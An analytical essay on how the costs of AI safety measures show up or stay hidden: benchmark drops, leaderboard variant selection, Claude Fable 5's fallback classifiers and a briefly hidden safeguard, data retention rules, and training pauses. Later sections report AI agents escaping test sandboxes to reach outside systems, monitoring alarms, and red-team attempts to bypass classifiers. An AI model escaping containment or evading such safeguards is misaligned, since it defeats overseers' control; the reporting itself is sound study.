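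A developer whose benchmark scores fall after safety training can still lose customers, because someone who chooses the top model on a list doesn't need to know why another model came third. The developer may also get no credit for the safety work that lowered its scores. This gives developers a reason to adopt methods like the two above, but also a reason to do less safety training.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Testing the two side by side would show how much those safeguards lower benchmark scores. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, pointed out that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

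Outsiders can sometimes compare scores themselves when a developer changes the safeguards on a model that is already available. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with a new classifier for cybersecurity requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. The re-released model scored 54.8%, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores barely changed on a separate test of professional work such as law and banking.

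Mercor attributed the drop to the classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The results support this, since a general decline in the model would probably have lowered scores on the professional tasks too. Fable 5 kept first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank by about half, to 9.5 points.

Comparing benchmark scores before and after safety training works only for large effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models' scores on 29 were too close together to separate the models well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A drop of one or two points caused by safety training could easily be mistaken for noise.

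### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers choose which results to include in a launch announcement, so if safety training lowered one score, they can leave that test out or report only an average. The 7B model in the SAVeR² experiments lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but gains on other tests kept the fall in its average to 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues published all the individual scores, but a reader who saw only the average would not suspect that the model had become worse at programming, a common use.

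The company can also choose between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The study used records of 2 million contests involving 243 models, and collected further contests from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models under test. Shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants there, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested 10. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

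Private testing raises scores partly through luck. A model's measured score varies with the votes it happens to receive, so the best of several measurements tends to be higher than a single one:

expected value of the highest of *N* scores > expected value of one score

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing many variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. (The paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.) They then submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real site twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error, but a developer that can discard the lower result still benefits from the chance difference. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models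 between them.

The second gap, of 38 points, is slightly larger than the 32 or so that a model would lose by refusing 20% of prompts on ethical grounds. A developer could therefore train several variants that differ in caution, test them in private and release the one that voters liked best. The public would never see how many points the more cautious variants had lost. Singh and colleagues don't show that any company did this, and it's impossible to tell from their data how Meta's variants differed.

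Many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of submitting their own models. One of these seemed to be shown to users less often than proprietary models, and when they asked the operators about it, they learned that some developers were testing variants privately.

Arena's operators disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to The Decoder, they stressed that only the publicly released model enters the ranking. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they argued that any bias from selection fades quickly as new votes arrive. They promised to state in Arena's policy that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. A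 technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, found negligible differences in a simulation with 50 identical entries and put the effect at a tenth or less of the paper's figure.

The programmer Simon Willison replied that the operators had avoided the main issue, which is that companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best result. The operators have a good answer to the problem of luck, because new votes will pull a lucky score back towards the model's true level. But new votes don't help when a developer has picked the variant that voters really do prefer, and the rejected variants' scores remain private.

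### How testers score blocked answers

Safety training changes the model itself, whereas a safeguard classifier works alongside it and leaves a trace when it intervenes. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a classifier declines comes back with a label for the policy area concerned. Testers can therefore attribute these losses to safety. They still have to decide how to count them, and in 2026 they did so in different ways:

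- Artificial Analysis let Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and counted those answers in Fable 5's score.
- Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the fallback answers and one that counted every blocked request as a failure.
- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone separately from the full set.
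- The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests at all. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports both main approaches. An evaluator can name a fallback model or record the refusal.

The choice made little difference to Fable 5's overall rank. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks and still placed Fable 5 first, about 5 points ahead of the best model from another company. Vals AI also placed it first, and counting blocked requests as failures only lowered its overall score from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 was 1 point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the tasks it handled alone and 2 points behind on the full set.

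Rankings in individual subjects changed far more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second in the Vals AI results with 93.18%. When blocked requests were counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th.

The same pattern appeared with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) again ranked it first, with other Claude models producing about 4% of the output. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the scores under both rules:

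| Benchmark | Fallback answers counted (%) | Blocked requests counted as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

Customers who have set up a fallback get roughly the performance in the left column, and those who haven't get the performance in the right column. Results also depend on the software used to run the test. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks on one of them when run through a program called Pi, but only 16.8% through Anthropic's Claude Code.

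Counting the fallback answers can hide a loss in performance even when the tester reports how often the fallback was used. On SRE Bench, the safeguards diverted 195 of 262 tasks to weaker models. The scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, while the weaker models solved only 32 of the 195 diverted tasks, or 16%. The diverted tasks may have been harder. Or Fable 5.1 might have solved many more of them than the weaker models did, in which case the safeguards reduced performance by far more than the gap between the two columns suggests. A tester would have to run Fable 5.1 without its classifiers to find out.

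## Claude Fable 5: safeguards first hidden, then shown

The safeguard classifiers that diverted those tasks visibly block some harmless requests. They also have a hidden cost, because they use computing power on every request they check, including the great majority they let through.

### Two costs of one safeguard

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The training examples came from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The classifiers raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

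A later version is much cheaper. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put the extra computing power at about 1%. Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap check, which reads the model's own internal activity, covers every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier:

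average overhead = cost of the cheap check + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the larger check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check adds 0.5% to the computing power needed for an answer and the larger classifier adds 20%. If 2.5% of exchanges go on to the larger classifier, the average overhead is 0.5% + 2.5% × 20%, or 1%. A false alarm in the first check only triggers the larger classifier, so the user never learns of it. Engineers can therefore make the first check overcautious, and its mistakes will use extra computing power instead of causing refusals.

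These figures don't apply to Fable 5. The earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry as well as offensive cybersecurity, so they were bound to catch many more harmless requests. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said how often the new classifiers intervened but not how much computing power they used. Users can't infer it from the price either, because Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted.

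The safeguards also took staff time, which outsiders learned about only because Anthropic mentioned it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also chose to release the model with broad classifiers rather than wait for more precise ones, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The false positives that users complained about were partly a result of that choice.

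### What users could see at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app notified the user. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would flag harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

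Even the open safeguards were easier to notice in some products than in others. Businesses that used Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. In the coding tool Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Examples were the systems that prepare training data, the software that spreads training over many chips, and the design of the chips themselves. The original system card, in a passage reproduced by thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three methods:

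- prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of additional weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Some press reports gave 0.05% instead. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Ready (2026) applied the 0.03% figure to developers rather than traffic.

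The average is small, but the effect on the organizations concerned could have been large. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. Companies that train models probably send more requests than most, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

Anthropic presented the restriction as a safety measure. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) cites a concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier could also stop people who ignored the terms.

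The restriction also protected Anthropic's business. thezvi suspected that Anthropic had both safety and commercial motives, and considered both legitimate. Mixed motives make it hard to attribute this cost to safety, because a company that cared only about its lead might have adopted the same rule.

### The case for hiding it

When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it explained why it had hidden them. If a model announces every time a safeguard intervenes, anyone can send it varied requests and learn what the safeguard blocks. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand people who know roughly what it catches. Building one takes time, and a developer in a hurry will block a wide range of requests similar to the dangerous ones to be safe. Because a hidden safeguard doesn't show when it intervenes, Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

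Judged only by users' answers, hiding the safeguard may have been the least harmful option, as thezvi conceded, because far fewer people would have received a worse answer than under a broad, visible block. But the same reasoning applies to cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards and accepted the false positives.

The argument also leaves out the effect on people whose requests the safeguard never touched. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers on machine learning are poor for ordinary reasons and that a hidden safeguard weakens another 0.03%. The safeguard would then account for only about 1 in 170 poor answers, but users couldn't tell which ones, so they would have reason to suspect it in all 170. thezvi similarly argued that a visible block affecting ten times as many requests and organizations would have been less disruptive.

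### The critics' case

Complaints began within hours of the release. Ready, who runs a small travel app and had trained its ranking system himself, argued that ordinary software companies now train and adjust models, as only AI laboratories did a few years ago, so nobody could be sure of staying outside the restricted area. If Claude gave him bad advice, he said, he would not know whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had taken effect.

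Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several of their comments. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

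Howard's objection would apply equally to a visible block. It is hard to answer if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. Anthropic's reasoning is stronger if the danger comes from developers with weak safeguards, but the rule, as described, covered a type of work regardless of how careful the developer was.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about the wider effect on safety policy. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. His criticism was more damaging than a complaint about a bad answer, because critics of the company had seen a safety cost and concluded that safety was a pretext.

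thezvi replied that every AI company already shapes its models' answers in ways that users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. The comparison has some force, since the effects of training can be invisible even to the developer. But anyone can test a public model for such habits, and they apply to everybody. Anthropic had designed this safeguard so that the people it was aimed at would not know about it.

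### The reversal

By the early afternoon of June 10, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. In a post to developers, reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic promised that within the week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. Businesses using the API would receive a reason for any refusal.

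Anthropic also admitted that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them strong would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. It didn't estimate how many more. The system card, revised on June 11, describes the new fallback and no longer contains the 0.03% figure. Anthropic recorded the replacement in the card's list of changes, but readers of the new version can't compare how widely the two safeguards apply.

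The critics had learned of the hidden safeguard from a paragraph in a 319-page document. None of the critics Goldman quotes described receiving a weakened answer, and Ready wrote about what might happen to his app. The outcry was therefore a response to Anthropic's disclosure. A developer that weakened answers on 0.03% of traffic and never mentioned it might have avoided criticism for a long time, which gives companies an unfortunate reason to disclose less. But secrecy is also risky, because an employee could reveal the practice and users sometimes notice changes themselves. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they said had made it worse.

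### Annoyance and distrust

The visible safeguards affected far more people. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests, and Agents' Last Exam found that the model refused about 35% of the exam's tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the biology blocks as a running joke. One observer said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions in the middle of a task.

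People who complained about these blocks mostly wanted Anthropic to make them more accurate. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company would tune them over time. thezvi was annoyed that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card, but found Opus 4.8 did the job well. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to losing it on 5% of requests was using Opus 4.8 for everything.

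Critics of the hidden safeguard questioned Anthropic's motives and asked whether they could rely on any answer about machine learning. Many people on social media insisted that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03%, but because the limit was hidden, they had only the company's word and no way to check it. With a visible fallback, users can count the interruptions themselves and report the mistaken ones.

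Zheng and colleagues found that people minded partial compliance less than an open refusal, but the Fable 5 case suggests that this advantage can disappear once users learn that a model withholds help on purpose.

Secrecy cannot account for the whole difference, however. The hidden safeguard was aimed at AI researchers, who are unusually vocal and had professional reasons to object. It also protected Anthropic from competitors in a way that the biology block did not. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Anthropic would have had to give similar users a visible safeguard and a hidden one on the same subject, which it did not do. The closest comparison is the change from a hidden to a visible safeguard on the same subject. After that change, thezvi considered the matter mostly settled, while some critics stayed angry. This is consistent with secrecy causing much of the reaction and the restriction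 itself causing the rest.

It is also impossible to tell whether either safeguard drove customers away. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, three days after the launch, because of a government order, and restored it on July 1, so any fall in use during June would mostly reflect the suspension. Price could also have affected use, because subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge only until June 22, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Journalists and bloggers collected comments from a few prominent people, whose opinions may not match what paying customers did.

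### How the visible cost came down

Over the next three months, Anthropic changed the safeguards several times. The changes did not all help users.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with deliberately broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, some of them mistaken |
| June 10–11 | Safeguard on frontier model development becomes visible | More false positives expected |
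| July 1 | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology then got through far more often. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

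The benefit depended heavily on the product. Across four products, total fallbacks fell by 67%, 55%, 17% and 7%, so users of the last would barely have noticed the update. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in each product, they must have made up about 79% of all fallbacks in the first product before the update, but only about 8% in the last.

Each fallback had also become less of a loss for the user. At launch, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. A count of fallbacks doesn't reflect this improvement, because answers from strong and weak substitutes count equally.

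Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises that the September change will bring 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and, in another passage, about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These would be the same only if every intervention removed had been a mistake. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, but not write code to exploit them. The old classifier was designed to block such searches, so the drop came partly from a decision to allow more and partly from better accuracy.

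The meaning of the biology figure also changes between announcements. In August, the 85% referred to biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second measure is closer to what ordinary users care about, but readers can't tell from either one how the classifier treats requests it should stop.

### Whether the protection held

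Classifiers also miss some harmful requests, and fallbacks can drop sharply whether the classifier misses few or many. In the following invented example, 10,000 biology requests include 100 that the classifier should block.

| Classifier | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total fallbacks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99 | 3,901 | 4,000 | 1 |
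| After a precise update | 98 | 502 | 600 | 2 |
| After a careless update | 60 | 540 | 600 | 40 |

Both updates cut fallbacks by 85%, and an ordinary user would be equally happy with either, even though the careless one misses 20 times as many harmful requests as the precise one.

Anthropic said it had verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could be used for good or harm. It published no miss rate from before or after the change. A detailed breakdown might help attackers find weak spots, but a single percentage for each version, measured on a private test set, would reveal little and would let readers compare the two.

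The published evidence on cybersecurity is stronger. Before the June launch, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests the partner tried. Testers working under a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way to bypass the safeguards, though the British government's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results apply to the classifiers as they were at launch. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations and the security company Gray Swan to test the cybersecurity safeguards, and reported no evidence of a critical failure.

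These tests suggest that a collapse in cybersecurity protection is unlikely. They don't show whether the relaxed classifier misses slightly more than the old one did, and they have little bearing on biology. Anthropic may have reduced false positives with almost no loss of safety, but the published figures would look much the same if it had given up some protection.

Users will notice if Fable 5 starts to explain their blood tests, but not if the classifier starts to miss more of other people's dangerous requests. Their complaints therefore push a developer to reduce false positives, but users would not know from their own experience if the developer had gone too far.

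### The rule on keeping business data

Anthropic added another visible safeguard with Fable 5, requiring business customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Many large companies had until then used Claude under *zero data retention*, where the provider does not store such data. The rule covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models of similar ability, even when customers used them through another company's cloud service.

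Anthropic stored the data to detect misuse spread over many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into questions that each look harmless, perhaps across several accounts. A classifier that checks one exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic also expected the data to help it identify false positives, so customers who gave up some privacy could have fewer requests wrongly blocked. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. According to The Decoder, Anthropic could keep the data for up to two years if the system flagged a violation.

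Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so it told those users that the change didn't affect them. The retention rule mattered only to organizations with a zero-retention agreement, and they could read about it before they sent a prompt. Unlike the false positives, retention was therefore a search quality, meaning one that customers can check before they use a product.

The rule made the model unusable for some organizations. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5, and the model did not appear in the version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that they used. The ARC Prize Foundation decided not to run its private tests because of the same rule. A bank whose regulator restricts who may hold its data cannot work around the rule the way a user can work around a false positive, by rephrasing the question or accepting the fallback.

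Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes businesses' objections. Letting another company store their sensitive data meant notifying their own customers, updating contracts and arranging audits. Some held material that only people with the right clearance may read, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and they didn't want Anthropic's employees reviewing it, even to investigate suspected misuse. According to Anthropic, most understood why monitoring was useful but objected to who stored and read the data.

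In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its data retention policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but it called retention essential. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer thought a safety measure could put it at a competitive disadvantage, although it does not show how many customers left.

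OpenAI, Anthropic's most visible rival, responded to the same problem with a system designed to provide the monitoring without the retention. On August 19 it announced that it was testing the system, called Private Safety Processing, with a few business customers. The system looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a limited warning signal without the underlying text. The data stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the key.

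Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. The Stack presented it as a reason for customers put off by the June rule to look again. It works as follows:

1. The customer keeps the records of its activity in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys if it wishes.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details.
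3. Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do about it.

Anthropic had worked on the system's design with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier probably did not prompt it. Customers' objections were probably reason enough to build it, though competition may have influenced the timing. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers who keep the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage. Some of the monitoring cost that once appeared in Anthropic's sales figures therefore now appears in those customers' storage bills.

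Under the June rule, Anthropic could investigate suspicious activity itself, but under the new arrangement it relies by default on the customer to review a warning. That should work well against stolen credentials, which harm the customer, but less well if the people reviewing the warnings are involved in the misuse. Anthropic describes the system as state-of-the-art at preventing misuse, but its announcement gives no detection rates for either arrangement.

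Anthropic also relaxed the rule before the replacement system was ready. It planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and in the meantime let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it was not sufficient, because effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. Anthropic had chosen which customers were eligible, and classifiers still checked their individual requests. But by its own reasoning, those checks could not replace the monitoring it had given up.

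## Delayed releases, announced pauses and shortened testing

Users can count how often Fable 5 hands a request to another model, but not how many weeks the developer spent testing it. In simplified form:

release date = end of training + testing time + other preparation

Outsiders normally know only the release date. Suppose a model comes out on May 24. Its developer may have finished training on March 1 and tested for 12 weeks, or finished on May 17 and tested for one. The launch looks the same either way. If the developer tests for one week and uses the other 11 to train the model further, the less-tested model may even be the better product.

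Outsiders therefore usually depend on someone telling them about a delay, a pause or a cut in testing. The table compares four cases, starting with the most visible. The last case comes from a Financial Times report.

| Event | Who learned of it, and when | From whom | Did they link it to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Users, at once | Nobody had to tell them | Only indirectly, because the government had ordered it |
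| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The public, on the day of the announcement | Anthropic | Yes, though it could also pass for marketing |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 and September 20 to October 1, 2026 | The public, in August and on September 25 | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI shortens its safety testing, reported in April 2025 | Newspaper readers, after the fact | Eight people familiar with the testing | Yes, as a cut to safety |

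### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models by using export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Users of Fable 5 could see that it was gone, and they could read in the press that the government was responsible. On June 16, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that the White House had shut down the company's flagship models.

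This was not strictly a safety cost, because Anthropic did not choose to give up the 19 days. But Stan argued that Anthropic's warnings about AI had backfired. If officials acted partly because of those warnings, the company was harmed by being open about risk. Stan's timeline doesn't show that the warnings caused the order, though.

The withdrawal gives a rough idea of how much a short, completely visible absence harms a developer's business. Three months later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic with no reason to flatter it, described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share sale in preparation. A longer delay that Anthropic chose itself might have done more harm, since customers could not have blamed the government for it.

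### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of ways to attack software through flaws unknown to its makers. Anthropic worked with leading cybersecurity companies to fix the flaws first, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

Anthropic announced the model and the restriction together and gave safety as the reason for the restriction. If it had said nothing, outsiders would not have noticed a delay, because they had no expected release date. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is quietly holding back a finished model or still training it.

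Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, so a restriction like this one invites the charge that it is marketing. Commentators had already voiced similar suspicions about Anthropic. After its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the risks of AI in January 2026, an article in Quartz said that it also read as "a positioning statement". Sceptics can also point to Stan's timeline, in which Anthropic weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model after all and filed to sell shares, all within six months.

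In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejected the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, because Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he might be wrong. That is one reader's judgement of an essay. The Mythos case offers better evidence, because companies can check whether the flaws reported in their software are real and would have been the first to know if Anthropic had exaggerated. Restricting Mythos also kept most paying customers from using Anthropic's best model.

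Neither point rules out a marketing benefit. Anthropic may have restricted the model for safety and also recovered part of the cost through publicity from the announcement.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

A pause in training doesn't change the product, so customers can't notice it themselves. OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during an internal test of hacking skills, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was also slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

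OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both developments. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. Axios described only a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). ChatGPT users that month could not have told which description was more accurate.

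The second pause began on September 20, after an AI agent in an isolated test environment used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI publicly disclosed the escape and the pause on September 25. For five days it had stopped training its newest models while ChatGPT and the API worked as usual, and no outsider seems to have noticed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

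The same newspaper report gives an even clearer example, from Anthropic, of how little outsiders can see. The company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which Claude models had left the test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was also delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence, so the delay protected them from a fault closely tied to an improvement. Most customers had never heard of the model, so they could not have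 noticed its absence.

Users did notice a shortage of computing power that month. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra, released by then, was using so much capacity. The sceptically titled *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covered the closed sign-ups together with the company's talk of a slowdown. A would-be subscriber who saw only the closed sign-up page could have mistaken the shortage for a safety measure. The demand for Astra also suggests that the August slowdown had not driven many customers away.

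Rivals did not visibly try to take advantage of the pauses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and suspended non-essential training, although its own incidents gave it enough reason to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a joint pause with competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But no competitor could confirm from outside that OpenAI had actually stopped.

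Investors' response is harder to judge because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Anthropic evidently expected investors to care about delays, since its share prospectus includes a warning about them and a revenue figure for recent models.

### Testing time cut from months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced its safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for newer models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The eight people also described fewer resources and less thorough work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

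Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", in a reply quoted by Outsource Accelerator. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing.

The argument about automation has some merit. If software can do in an afternoon what once took a team a month, a shorter test can be just as thorough, so the number of days is a poor measure of safety work. GPT-4 may also be an unfair standard for models that differed less from their predecessors. But automation helps most with tests that someone has already designed, and less when an expert has to explore a new model to find out what it can do. OpenAI could have supported its reply by publishing the number of tests and the hours of expert work for each model.

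Another dispute was about testing *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model that is still in training. Testing a checkpoint while training continues adds little or no time before release. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Customers can't settle this disagreement because they receive only the final version.

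OpenAI's safety reports contained a few clues for attentive readers. The o3-mini report said that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples), but gave no such results for newer models. Readers could not tell from this whether the company had skipped the test, run it and left out the results, or thought it unnecessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not following through on its commitment.

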